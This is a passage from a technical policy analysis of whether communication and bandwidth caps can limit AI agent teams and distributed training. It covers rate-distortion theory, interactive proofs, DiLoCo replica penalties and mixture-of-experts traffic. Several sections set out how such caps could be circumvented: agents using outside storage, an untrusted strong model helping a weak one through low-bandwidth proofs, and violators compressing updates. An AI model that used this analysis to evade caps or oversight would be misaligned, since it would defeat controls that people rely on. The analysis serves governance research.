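Outside storage solves much of this problem. An agent that can open any entry in a stored table can follow k links with k reads, even if its context holds only one or two entries at a time. It would take about as many steps as the team and send no messages to other agents. Capping communication between agents would then achieve little unless the cap also covered storage. An agent that can read the table only from beginning to end would take far longer to follow the same chain, because it may have to move through much of the table for each link.

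Real projects also mix all three kinds of task. Agents fixing a program might look up where a function is defined, track how a variable changes and trace an error through a series of function calls. A cap could slow the tracking and tracing but not the lookup, so its effect on the project would depend on which part takes longest. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agent workflows and found that messages helped when the agent doing the work lacked useful context, but had mixed effects when it already had enough.

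Agents also have to work out what to send, whereas the proofs assume the best possible method. In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents organised their own communication. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 62% of tasks that mainly required collecting separate results, but on only 12% of those where any agent might need information from any other. The agents often gathered enough information but failed to combine it, which a faster link would not fix.

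## How much a limited message can convey

The three views first differ on how much a given number of bits can convey. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, supports part of each view.

### Sending a number approximately

Suppose a sensor measures a quantity that follows a bell curve, such as the width of a machine part, and sends it to a controller. Without a message, the controller's best guess is the average width, and its mean squared error equals the variance, σ². Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the smallest error, D, that any method can achieve with R bits per measurement. For a bell curve, the formula is:

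D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

Each extra bit per measurement can halve the typical error, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. At that rate, 25% of the original squared error remains with one bit, 6.25% with two, and about 1.6% with three.

The sensor can approach these figures only by encoding many measurements together. If it sends one bit about a single part, its best option is to report whether the width is above or below average, which leaves about 36% of the squared error.

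The first bit removes by far the most error, and the third removes less than five percentage points. This helps explain how developers could train models while sending 2 or 4 bits per value instead of 32. But a required level of precision still sets a minimum number of bits. For example, a controller that can tolerate at most 1% of the original squared error needs at least 3.3 bits per measurement with any code.

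### Sending text word for word

A sender can shorten a text by leaving out what the receiver could have predicted. Suppose both have the same language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to encode likely tokens in fewer bits than unlikely ones. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10.

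Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, calculated how far 80 models could compress newly published text. News articles shrank to 10.8% of their original size with a model of 0.8 billion weights and to 7.5% with one of 31 billion. A 100-word paragraph has about 600 characters, or 4,800 bits, so it would compress to about 520 bits with the smaller model and 360 with the larger one. The same paragraph would take about 2,270 bits at the 17 bits per token that Scher and Thiergart allow.

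Better models therefore let the same link carry more text, but the gains shrink. The larger model has about 40 times as many weights as the smaller one but uses about 30% fewer bits. The curve Tan and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at about 6.1% for news, so even an enormous model of the same kind would save less than a fifth more. Newer models could change that limit.

Knowing the topic also helps compress a message. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues halved the size of compressed chat logs by adapting the shared model to the subject of each conversation. They also note that both ends must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable.

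### Sending only what the receiver needs

Most receivers want an answer to some question and have no use for an exact copy of the sender's data. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in *The information bottleneck method*, is a way of finding the shortest message that keeps a chosen amount of useful information. Let X be the sender's data, T the message and Y what the receiver needs to know. The method chooses T to make this quantity as small as possible:

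I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

In this formula, I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how much of the sender's data the message carries, and the second measures how much of that the receiver can use. The parameter β sets how many extra bits the sender will send to give the receiver one more useful bit. When β is low, the best choice is to send nothing, and as β rises, the message keeps more detail.

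Suppose a shop's order record has ten independent yes-or-no entries, each equally likely to be yes or no. The receiver wants to predict whether the order will ship today and whether the customer will return it. One entry records whether the payment has cleared, which determines whether the order will ship today. Another records whether the item is a gift, which predicts whether the customer will return it correctly 89% of the time and so provides half a bit of information about returns. The other eight entries are irrelevant to both predictions. The table gives the formula's value for four possible messages, and the lowest value in each column is the best.

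| Message | Cost in bits | Useful bits | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Payment entry | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | **−0.5** | −2 |
| Payment and gift entries | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 | **−2.5** |
| Whole record | 10 | 1.5 | 9.25 | 7.75 | 5.5 |

Sending the whole record is never the best choice, because the eight other entries make the message longer without adding anything useful. A cap of two bits per order would not deprive the receiver of any useful information. Widening the channel wouldn't help, since no message can convey more about Y than the sender's data contains. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) uses this rule to explain the trade-off.

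According to *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that deep networks compress their inputs in a similar way during training, but Saxe and colleagues replied in 2019 that this result depended on the particular set-up.

The method assumes that the sender knows how its data relate to the receiver's question. Chu and Shen give an example in which a sensible-looking summary is useless. One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. If each reports the probability that the two types match, both report 50% whatever they have seen. If one agent instead names its connector type, which takes a single bit, the other can tell whether the two match. In a test with more complicated orders, two Qwen models gave exactly the right probabilities for what each agent knew, but combining those probabilities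 produced the correct answer in only 44 of 60 cases, compared with all 60 when the specifications were forwarded.

### When a message is too short to matter

Some messages are so short that even the best choice of contents can't help much. The proof imagines a receiver that has to manage without the sender:

1. Suppose a receiver gets a b-bit message and then succeeds at a task with probability p.
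2. Now remove the sender. The receiver picks one of the 2^b possible messages at random and proceeds as if it had arrived.
3. With a probability of 1 in 2^b, this is the message the sender would have chosen, and the receiver then succeeds as often as before.
4. The receiver's chance of success without the sender is therefore at least p ÷ 2^b.

If q is the receiver's best chance without a message, then:

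p ≤ 2^b × q

A message of b bits can multiply the chance of success by at most 2^b, because a receiver without the message could guess it correctly with probability 2^-b. Cryptographers use the same limit to work out how much a leak can weaken a secret. *Fuzzy Extractors* proves that leaking λ bits makes a secret at most λ bits easier to guess, and *Quantum Computational Unpredictability Entropy and Quantum Leakage Resilience* (2025) applies the guessing argument to attackers with limited computing power. The limit also holds for conversations, where b counts only the bits that reach the receiver. The receiver's own questions don't count, because it could guess the replies without asking anyone.

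The gain is often smaller than 2^b. *Qudits offer no advantages over dits for sending random messages* (2025) shows that with d different signals, the best possible chance of correctly identifying one of several possibilities is the sum of the d largest probabilities. Suppose a detective has four suspects with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. One bit provides two signals, so an informant can raise the detective's chance of naming the culprit from 50% to 75%, but can't double it to 100%.

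A receiver that can check its own answers can do better than guessing by trying every possible message in turn until an answer passes the check. This replaces a b-bit message with at most 2^b trials. The table assumes a thousand trials per second.

| Message | Bits | Largest possible gain | Time to try every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | 1,024-fold | 1 second |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | about a million-fold | 17 minutes |
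| Forty yes-or-no answers | 40 | about a trillion-fold | 35 years |
| 100-word paragraph, compressed | 360 | about 10^108-fold | about 10^97 years |
| 100-word paragraph, uncompressed | 4,800 | about 10^1,445-fold | about 10^1,434 years |

Ten bits can form only 1,024 different messages, so a designer who let only ten bits through could be confident that they gave the receiver nothing it couldn't have found by trying and checking about a thousand possibilities. But a paragraph could contain a password, a proof or the key step of a plan that the receiver would never have found alone.

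Even for ten bits, the limit matters only when the receiver's chances of success without the message are very low. Ten bits can't raise a one-in-a-million chance above about one in a thousand. But if the receiver already succeeds once in a thousand attempts, ten bits might be enough to make it succeed every time. A receiver can answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time by tossing a coin, so a single bit from someone who knows the answer can make it right every time, however hard the question is.

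### Ten answers from a stronger model

Rinberg and colleagues tested how much ten bits of help could improve a language model's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming, and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about each of its solutions. The larger Claude Opus 4.5, which had access to the correct solution, answered the questions, and Haiku revised its work. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, Haiku's revisions succeeded 23% to 72% of the time on the easier tests and 7% to 38% of the time on the harder ones. Opus's full answers would have taken up to 18,000 bits.

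Most of this improvement didn't come from the ten bits, because Haiku did nearly as well in a second version where it answered its own questions. In a third version, Opus wrote the questions too. The table gives the percentage of those problems that Haiku then solved.

| Test | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
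| Geometry (MATH) | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

Opus's answers raised Haiku's score in geometry by about nine percentage points, the largest gain from answers alone on any test, but lowered its score in competition mathematics. Gains in programming were larger when Opus also wrote the questions, but Haiku then received the questions as well as the answers, far more than ten bits of information in total.

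Raising the number of questions from 10 to 100 brought only small, inconsistent gains. When the method failed on programming problems, Haiku had often asked about topics like error handling and missed the bug, so more answers to questions like those wouldn't have fixed the program.

### Convincing a weak checker

Longer conversations can do far more, as the theory of interactive proofs shows. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the theory in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover's replies may be false, so the verifier accepts an answer only if they pass its checks.

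Building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two sets of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP is the set that a verifier can settle in this way in a reasonable time. PSPACE is the set that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE includes questions about who wins certain board games with perfect play, where there are far too many possible lines of play to search.

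The central technique lets the verifier check a sum that has too many terms to add up. As a small example, let f(x, y) = x + 2xy. The verifier has to check the prover's claim that f sums to 4 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover sends a formula for the sum with x left open: g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 4x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, which gives g(5) = 20. The prover must now justify the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 20.
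3. The prover sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 5 + 10y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 20.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, which gives h(7) = 75. It calculates f(5, 7) itself, also gets 75, and accepts.

A prover that claimed a total of 6 would have to send a different straight line in step 1, which would meet the correct line at no more than one point. Unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the prover would have to defend another false claim in the next step. The verifier's own calculation at the end would almost certainly expose the false claim.

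With 100 variables, the sum would have 2^100 terms, but the exchange would need only about 100 of these steps. If each formula had four 128-bit coefficients, the prover would send about 51,000 bits in total. A 1-kilobit-per-second link could carry that in less than a minute.

This is consistent with the 2^b limit, which is far too weak to rule anything out at 51,000 bits. A verifier that trusted the prover would need only the one-bit answer, so nearly all of the communication serves to make the verifier certain that the answer is correct. A low bandwidth cap would therefore do little to stop a weak component from benefiting from a much stronger one, even an untrusted one. A tight cap on rounds would probably hinder it more, because researchers believe that verifiers can settle far fewer questions when the number of rounds is fixed.

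The theorem has limited practical use because it covers only precisely stated questions and the prover may need an enormous amount of computing. A language model advising another on a business plan can't offer this kind of proof.

### Whether stronger models write denser summaries

When one agent summarises a document for another, it usually writes ordinary prose, which contains a lot of padding. If stronger models pad their summaries less, a fixed cap on message length becomes less restrictive as models improve. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*. One model summarised a long document with a particular question in mind, and a second model answered the question from the summary.

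In one study, researchers estimated how much information a summary carried by taking 20 documents and calculating how likely a model would be to write that summary from each one. A vague summary that would fit any of them conveys almost nothing about its source. A summary that could have come from only one document gets the highest possible score, log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

Within the Qwen-2.5 family, a model with 7 billion weights wrote summaries that were 4.6 times shorter than those of a model with 1.5 billion, conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token, and led to answers that were 1.6 times as accurate. The total information in each summary rose by only about 20% (5.5 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 1.2), so most of the gain in bits per token came from using fewer words. The true increase in total information may be larger, because the best summaries came close to the maximum that the estimate allows.

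Much of the remaining text was also unnecessary, since accuracy hardly changed when He and colleagues asked for three sentences instead of nine. Even so, about 30% of the summarising models' errors came from leaving out necessary details. One fictional patient's cancer had spread to seven parts of the body, but the summary named only two and covered the rest with the phrase "multiple metastases".

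A larger summariser also helped more than a larger reader. On medical records, replacing a summariser of about 1 billion weights with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the reader, the model that answered the questions, from 70 billion weights to 405 billion raised it by 12%. If the same is true of agent teams, a developer working under a cap would gain more by upgrading the agents that write the messages than the one that reads them.

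The models in these tests are small and old by current standards, and the trend has exceptions. Larger Llama models wrote longer summaries of chat histories than smaller ones. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) reports that models vary widely in how well they perform when they have to write tersely, and that size doesn't predict which ones do well.

*When Less is More* (2026) found the opposite trend in models trained to compress text into lists of numbers, which another model then turns back into text. The researchers tested them on passages that contradict common knowledge, such as one that gives Einstein's birthplace as France. At 16-fold compression, a Llama model with 3 billion weights preserved the altered fact 82% of the time, compared with 65% for one with 90 billion. The larger models more often replaced surprising details with familiar ones, such as by changing a white strawberry to a red one.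 This is a serious fault in a message because the receiver is least able to guess the surprising details. These compressors don't write summaries in words, so the result may not apply to ordinary agents.

Shorter summaries also help less when the limit is on bits than when it is on tokens. Rinberg and colleagues had Opus rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible. The new versions were about four times shorter, but after compression they still took up about half as many bits as the compressed originals, because the phrases Opus cut were predictable and had already compressed to very few bits. A 4.6-fold saving in tokens might therefore be a much smaller saving in bits on a link that already carries compressed text.

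Agents can fit more into a short message by giving up readable prose. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) reports that, under strong compression, dense text written for other models preserved more question-answering accuracy than ordinary summaries did. Agents could also exchange their internal states instead of text, but that takes much more bandwidth.

How much a denser style matters depends on whether the message limit was restricting the agents. In *TeamGym* (2026), agents with different pieces of information had to reach a joint decision. Their success rate rose from 55% to 79% as the limit on each message rose from 32 tokens to 128, but it didn't improve further at 256, so a limit of 128 wasn't restricting these teams. If later models could fit the same content into a quarter of the space, a limit of 32 would barely restrict them either.

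Some tasks, such as checking the bank agents' lists for a shared account, require agents to exchange a proven minimum number of bits, and better models wouldn't reduce that minimum.

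## Whether the training penalty stays small at scale

Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for training a language model, so the claim that communication caps only make training less efficient rests on experiments. In these experiments, the penalty for synchronising infrequently shrinks as models get larger but grows as developers add replicas.

### Larger models lose less

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training at nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion weights. The DiLoCo replicas synchronised every 30 steps. For models of up to 2.4 billion weights, the researchers tested one, two, four and eight replicas and tuned the step sizes and batch size for each combination. For the two largest models, they took these settings from the trends in the smaller runs and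 tested at most four replicas. The table shows how far DiLoCo's final loss was above or below that of data-parallel training.

| Weights | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
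| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty for eight replicas fell with every increase in model size, and at 10 billion weights two replicas beat data-parallel training. But a single DiLoCo replica, which has no other replica to communicate with, also beat data-parallel training. The benefit comes from the momentum in DiLoCo's outer update, which developers with fast links can also use. Compared with a single replica, using two made no difference at 10 billion weights, and using eight carried a penalty of about 1.5% at 2.4 billion.

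The penalty for four replicas also stopped shrinking. The trend lines that Charles and colleagues fitted imply that four replicas would overtake data-parallel training at roughly 4 billion weights, but four replicas were still 0.3% behind at 10 billion. Better tuning might close that gap.

All these runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, but developers often use far more. When Charles and colleagues trained on 4 and 16 times as much text, with up to four replicas, the pattern hardly changed.

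### How often replicas have to synchronise

Charles and colleagues also varied the interval between exchanges from 1 step to 300. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results. Above one step, loss rose slowly as the interval grew, and more slowly for larger models.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, tested eight replicas of a model with 178 million weights. Exchanging updates every 240 steps instead of every 30 cut communication to an eighth and raised the loss from 2.950 to 3.008, or 2%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a much larger penalty at longer intervals. DiLoCo's perplexity rose from 18.65 with exchanges every 100 steps to 22.67 with exchanges every 500, an increase in loss of nearly 7%. So the good result with 500 steps in the original DiLoCo test, which began with a period of ordinary training, doesn't hold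 in every set-up.

Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth these intervals would save on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, data-parallel training needed 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with exchanges every 300 steps needed 13. To keep them computing half the time, the two methods needed 127 and 0.7. Even 0.7 gigabits per second is nearly 90 times the cap of 1 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, so a violator would have to compress the messages as well or accept a much slower run.

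### What a small loss costs in computing

A penalty of 1% or 2% sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that making up for it can take a lot of extra computing. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their DiLoCo results, with N for the number of weights and M for the number of replicas:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by only 6.6%. Going from one replica to eight raises it by 2.4%, since 8^0.0116 is about 1.024. To cancel that increase, the model has to grow by a factor of:

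8^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985) ≈ 1.28

Training text grows in proportion to the model's size, so the computing grows with the square of that size. Eight replicas therefore need about 1.6 times as much computing as one to reach the same loss. By the same calculation, 10,000 replicas would need a model about 3 times as large and about 9 times as much computing.

Epoch AI used the same study to estimate factors of 1.5 for eight replicas and 6 for 10,000. The second figure follows if every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the penalty by 1.5. Reaching 10,000 takes more than four such increases, so the difference between 1.5 and 1.6 compounds into one between 6 and 9.

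Both figures for 10,000 replicas are extrapolations from experiments that stopped at eight. The formula gives the same percentage penalty for models of every size, but the measured penalty shrank as models grew. At 2.4 billion weights, making up the 1.1% gap between eight replicas and data-parallel training would take only about 1.25 times as much computing. Charles and colleagues tried three other formulas, and the one that best predicted results they had set aside has the number of replicas in the exponent. At 10,000 replicas, that formula predicts meaninglessly large losses. With data on at most eight replicas, there is no good way to choose between the formulas.

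### Dozens of replicas

The number of replicas a developer needs depends on how many chips can work together over fast links. A company joining four large data centres needs only four replicas. Under Scher and Thiergart's plan for groups of 128 chips, training on a cluster of 16,000 chips would require 125 replicas.

Recent experiments with that many replicas found larger penalties than the formula gives. When Horoi and colleagues trained the 178-million-weight model with 128 replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% above that of data-parallel training and 17% above that of a single replica. The formula gives about 6%. Part of the difference may come from the batch size, which Horoi and colleagues kept fixed and Charles and colleagues tuned. *LACCO* (2026), which also fixed the batch size, reports that DiLoCo's loss rose by 6.9% between 2 and 16 replicas of a 134-million-weight model. The penalty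 was still smaller for a larger model. With 64 replicas, Horoi and colleagues measured 10.9% at 178 million weights and 8.7% at 512 million.

Infrequent synchronisation causes only part of the penalty. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained with 64 replicas and found a loss 11.4% above data-parallel training when the replicas averaged their weights every 30 steps, and still 9.6% above when they averaged after every step. They trace the penalty to the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. In data-parallel training, the replicas average their gradients before applying the rule, but in DiLoCo each replica first applies the rule to its own noisy gradient.

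Suppose two replicas compute gradients of +3 and −1 for the same weight, and the update rule keeps only the sign. If they average the gradients first, they get +1, so the update is +1. If each applies the rule first, they get +1 and −1, which cancel out. The order also matters for AdamW, the most common optimiser, because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. When more replicas share a fixed batch, each has less data per step, so its gradient is noisier.

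The penalty is smaller with other optimisers. With 96 replicas of a 512-million-weight model, synchronised every 30 steps, AdamW's loss was 12% above its own data-parallel result, while the loss for SPlus, a newer optimiser, was 2.1% above its own. This comparison slightly favours SPlus, because it did worse than some other optimisers in data-parallel training. Its loss with 96 replicas was 3.9% above the best data-parallel result for any optimiser.

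Horoi and colleagues changed the outer update instead. Their method, IsoLoCo, evens out the averaged pseudo-gradient so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. It cut the penalty at 128 replicas from 16.5% to 9.7%. Most of the gain came from shrinking the dominant directions, which fits Sarfi and colleagues' suspicion that DiLoCo's momentum pushes the model too far along a few of them.

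These improvements are equivalent to a large increase in computing. On the trend line that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training, making up for a loss 16.5% too high would take about 25 times as much computing, compared with about 1.5 times as much for a loss 2.1% too high.

*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller penalty. In its method, each replica sends only some of its weights to only some of the other replicas after every step. Going from 8 to 128 replicas of a 134-million-weight model raised the loss by 1.3%, compared with 5.6% for an earlier method in which each replica sent its full model to two others.

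However, the small penalty at 128 replicas came with a lot of traffic. At each step, every replica sent 3.125% of the weights to half as many peers as there were replicas. Each replica therefore sent an eighth of a model per step with 8 replicas (4 × 3.125%) and two models with 128 (64 × 3.125%), which is about as much as data-parallel training sends. SPICE is better evidence for small numbers of replicas on unreliable links. When Cagnasso and colleagues cut some of the links among eight replicas to 100 megabits per second, training kept about two-thirds of its speed, or 86% when replicas didn't wait for late messages. Data-parallel training failed to complete most of its updates.

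All the experiments here with more than 20 replicas used models with fewer than 600 million weights. If the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow, it could be modest for 125 replicas of a leading model, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Skills after fine-tuning

Two models with similar losses could still differ in what they learn later. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, using nanochat, a small open-source project that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained a model with 550 million weights on eight workers that synchronised every 100 steps, then trained it further on conversations and exercises.

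After the first stage, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a collection of benchmarks, against 0.207 for the data-parallel model. After the later stages, it answered 24% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 44% for the data-parallel model, and 25% of a set of exam questions, compared with 33%. These are multiple-choice tests, mostly with four options, so the DiLoCo model did no better than chance. Switching to data-parallel training for the later stages didn't help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas' internal representations had diverged in a way that later training couldn't repair.

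A simpler possible explanation is that the run went badly from the start. The DiLoCo model's loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher after the first stage, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of about 0.045 for eight replicas at the same size. Acker and colleagues took their settings from that study instead of tuning them, but used a longer interval and a different mix of optimisers.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports the opposite result for larger models. After identical fine-tuning, a model with 5 billion weights trained with eight replicas scored 35.4% on school mathematics, while its data-parallel counterpart scored 23.8%. It scored slightly higher in programming but lower on a harder knowledge test, at 18.6% against 21.4%. These mixed results show no sign of a collapse.

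In the same paper, a small penalty disappeared with longer training. A model with 2 billion weights averaged 54.4% on text benchmarks after 26 billion tokens, compared with 55.1% for data-parallel training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it led 64.9% to 64.5%. In the shorter training, going from eight replicas to 16 left text scores about the same but lowered the average on image tasks from 37.6% to 33.6%.

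### When loose coupling saves computing

In data-parallel training, one broken chip can hold up all the others. The new version of DiLoCo lets each replica train at its own pace. A central program merges whichever updates have arrived and gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text.

The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, so a chip failed somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. Data-parallel training used 58% of the cluster's capacity for useful work, even when it could drop broken chips and continue. Training with eight replicas used 88%, and the trained models scored about the same.

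That is 1.5 times as much useful work from the same chips, close to the 1.6 times as much computing that eight replicas need under the fitted formula. A developer with a cluster that large might therefore choose loosely connected replicas even when fast links are available. Methods that get around a bandwidth cap will probably keep improving even if nobody wants to evade one.

### Proven minimums for simpler learning problems

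Theorists have proved how much communication some simpler kinds of learning need. Suppose several machines each hold noisy measurements of the same d numbers and must together produce an estimate as accurate as if one machine held all the data. *Information-theoretic lower bounds for distributed statistical estimation with communication constraints* (Zhang, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves that if each machine sends one message, that message must contain roughly one bit for each of the d numbers, ignoring logarithmic factors. A much shorter message has no room for information about most of the numbers, so the group loses the benefit of that machine's measurements of them.

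Longer exchanges between the machines don't avoid this. Braverman, Garg, Ma and colleagues (2016) proved in *Communication Lower Bounds for Statistical Estimation Problems via a Distributed Data Processing Inequality* that total communication still grows with d times the number of machines, even when it is known in advance that nearly all the numbers are zero.

These theorems don't cover neural networks, but they allow a rough comparison. If the same minimum applied to a model with 405 billion weights, each replica would have to send about 51 GB over the whole run, which would take 14 hours at 1 MB per second. The compression used for Covenant-72B sends about 0.22 bits per weight at each exchange, so a run with 1,000 exchanges would send about 220 times the minimum. The known theorems therefore don't rule out methods that send far less data, though they don't show that such methods exist.

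Arjevani and Shamir (2015), in *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization*, studied the number of rounds. They considered problems in which the error forms a single bowl, so that any path downhill leads to the same lowest point. In each round, a machine can send roughly one list of d numbers. For a broad class of algorithms, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to:

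√(δ ÷ λ) × log(1 ÷ ε)

Here ε is the acceptable error, λ is how steeply the bowl curves in its flattest direction, and δ is how much the curvature differs between one machine's data and another's. If λ is 0.0001 and the machines hold unrelated data, with δ equal to 1, then √(δ/λ) is 100. If the machines hold random shares of the same data, δ is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples on each machine. With 10,000 examples each, δ is about 0.01 and √(δ/λ) is about 10, so the machines need about a tenth as many rounds.

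A cap should therefore obstruct learning more when each side holds different data. The evidence for this is weaker in language models, since DiLoCo did about as well whether or not the replicas trained on different subjects. In any case, a violator could copy the training text to every group before starting, because text takes up much less space than gradients.

### Trading time for bandwidth

Running for longer can make up for a slow link, and the cost depends on how sending time compares with computing time:

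slowdown ≈ 1 + (time to send ÷ time to compute between exchanges)

If replicas compute for 20 minutes and then spend 10 minutes exchanging data, a run that needs three months of computing takes four and a half months. If they can compute while sending, the exchange adds no time. But if each exchange takes 33 hours, the run takes about 100 times as long as the computing alone, whether or not they compute while sending.

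Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods go out of date. A company planning a three-month run could therefore tolerate roughly a twofold slowdown. With a 13-fold slowdown, it would finish three years late. If the computing used to train leading models kept growing fivefold each year, it would increase 125-fold during that delay, so the cap would affect the company almost as much as a ban.

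The six-month limit comes from competition, so it might not apply to a government breaking a treaty. If the treaty has stopped everyone else, a model that arrives three years late could still be the best in the world. A cap meant to enforce a treaty therefore has to slow training by much more than one meant to put a company at a disadvantage.

There is also a limit to how much a cap can slow a cluster. If each group of chips can hold the whole model, one group can train it alone. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips in around two months. If that cluster were divided into 125 groups of 128, a single group could finish in about 21 years, so a cap could make training at most about 125 times slower. A cap that slowed training a hundredfold would already remove nearly all the benefit of connecting the groups, and lowering it further would achieve almost nothing. To slow training more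 than that, inspectors would need to make the groups smaller.

Delay sets a separate limit, because training steps have to happen in order. If developers split every layer across a link, each step has to wait for at least four messages per layer. With 20 tokens of text per weight, Epoch AI calculates that the largest model they can train is:

N ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

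For a three-month run with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 400 trillion weights. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, it would be about 65 billion weights, and doubling the training time would only double that limit. Developers avoid this limit by keeping each replica on one side of the slow link, so the delay affects only the occasional exchanges between replicas.

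### The gap in computing power

A shortage of chips holds back training over the internet. Faster links wouldn't solve that shortage, and the penalty for using many replicas makes it worse. If 10,000 replicas need 6 to 9 times as much computing for the same result, matching a leading model would take 6,000 to 9,000 times as much computing as the largest internet runs of late 2025, instead of 1,000 times. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, the penalty would delay catching up by roughly a year and a half.

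Epoch AI counted AI chips worldwide equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and the largest data centres held less than 2% of them. The difficulty is persuading the owners to contribute their chips. For comparison, Epoch AI values the machines that run Bitcoin at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a data centre that could train a leading model. From this and the record of volunteer computing, it estimates that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, provide 50 to 5,000 times as much computing. The top of that range exceeds the thousandfold gap of late 2025, but not the 6,000-fold gap that remains after allowing for 10,000 replicas.

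## Whether models can be designed around a cap: mixture-of-experts evidence

Most of the methods described so far change what replicas send during training but don't change the model. Developers can also redesign the model so that its parts exchange less data. Mixture-of-experts models are a good test of how far redesign can reduce communication, because they already consist of separate sub-networks and some of their designers had to work with slow links.

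### How a token reaches its experts

An ordinary, or dense, model uses nearly all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only those of a few experts in each layer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs, even though Llama has fewer weights.

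The experts take up too much memory for one chip, so developers spread them over many. Each expert layer then works as follows:

1. A token arrives as a list of d activations, x. The router multiplies x by a table of weights to give every expert a score.
2. The router picks the k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into shares, g, that add up to 1.
3. The token's chip sends x to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Engineers call this step dispatch.
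4. Each chosen expert, E, calculates an output and sends it back. The token's chip adds up the outputs in proportion to their shares, a step called combine:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

The next layer needs y, so the chips normally have to finish this exchange before they can continue. For a batch of T tokens, the traffic in each layer is proportional to T × k × d. The total number of experts doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer can add experts without adding traffic.

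Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, estimate how this traffic compares with the computing it supports. Their example is Qwen3-235B, a model that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, running on 64 of Nvidia's GB200 chips:

communication time ÷ computing time = 5F ÷ 4mB ≈ 9

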